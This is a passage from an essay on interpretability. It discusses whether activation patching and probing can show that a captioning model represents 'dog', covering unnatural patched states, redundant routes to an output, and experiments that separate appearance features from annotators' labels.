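In practice the directions won't be fully separate. Coyotes that people call "dog" probably look more like dogs than other coyotes do, so $d_{\text{word}}$ will contain some information about appearance. Matching the photographs carefully can reduce this but not remove it, because the model can predict the annotator's word only from the picture.

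### Unnatural states and spare routes

A patched model may be in a state that no photograph would produce. Wang and Xu added five times the average difference between two quarters, and up to ten times in some tests. With $\alpha = 5$, our researcher would give the cat picture a dog signal several times stronger than a typical dog produces, while other vectors would still encode the cat's ears and tail. If the model then writes something odd, we learn little about how it handles ordinary dogs. Using smaller multiples or copying states from real photographs helps, but combining a dog state with a cat picture is still artificial.

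Negative results can also mislead. If the researcher removes the dog state and the caption still mentions a dog, the model may have another way to produce the word. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models* reports hints that Othello-GPT has several ways of predicting legal moves late in the game. In most of the models that Wang and Xu tested, an edit that no longer worked at the object's name worked again in deeper layers at the end of the prompt. To show that the caption doesn't depend on a dog state, the researcher would have to remove that state everywhere the model could use it at once, and each further edit makes the model's internal state less natural.

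The model may also have no single dog state to remove. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists assumptions common to methods of this kind, such as that a concept is one direction in one layer and stays the same in every context. If "dog" has several representations, or depends on interactions between layers, a linear patch will affect only part of it.

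### Used, but about what?

Suppose the dog state passes every test. A probe can read it, the caption and the answers depend on it, and it is sometimes wrong. It could still represent dog-like pixels or the word annotators type, rather than the animal. Harding sets aside the question of what the state represents by stipulating the task it is a representation for. A patch gives the same result whether we take that task to be matching reference captions or describing the animal.

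Researchers can narrow the possibilities by showing the model dogs without leads, leads without dogs, coyotes, drawings and dogs in unusual light, and recording when the state is active. If the state is active whenever there is a lead, with or without a dog, it isn't a dog state, however well it controls the caption. If it is active for dogs in every kind of picture, but not for the things that usually appear with them, "dog" explains its behaviour better than a list of particular pixel patterns, which would be long and arbitrary.

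Researchers can also train one copy of a model on ordinary annotators' captions and another on a zoologist's captions of the same photographs. If the annotators' copy has a state that is active for both dogs and coyotes they mislabeled as dogs, while the zoologist's copy has one that is active only for dogs, the state depends on what people typed. If both copies separate the animals in the same way and differ only in the word they produce, the captions explain the choice of word but not the state. Saved copies from different stages of training would show whether the state came to control the caption as the state got better at picking out dogs, or only as the model learned the annotators' habits.

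None of these tests can distinguish a real dog from a china dog that produces exactly the same pixels, because the model's internal states will be identical too. On a selection theory, only the model's training could make its dog state an error when the image shows the china dog.
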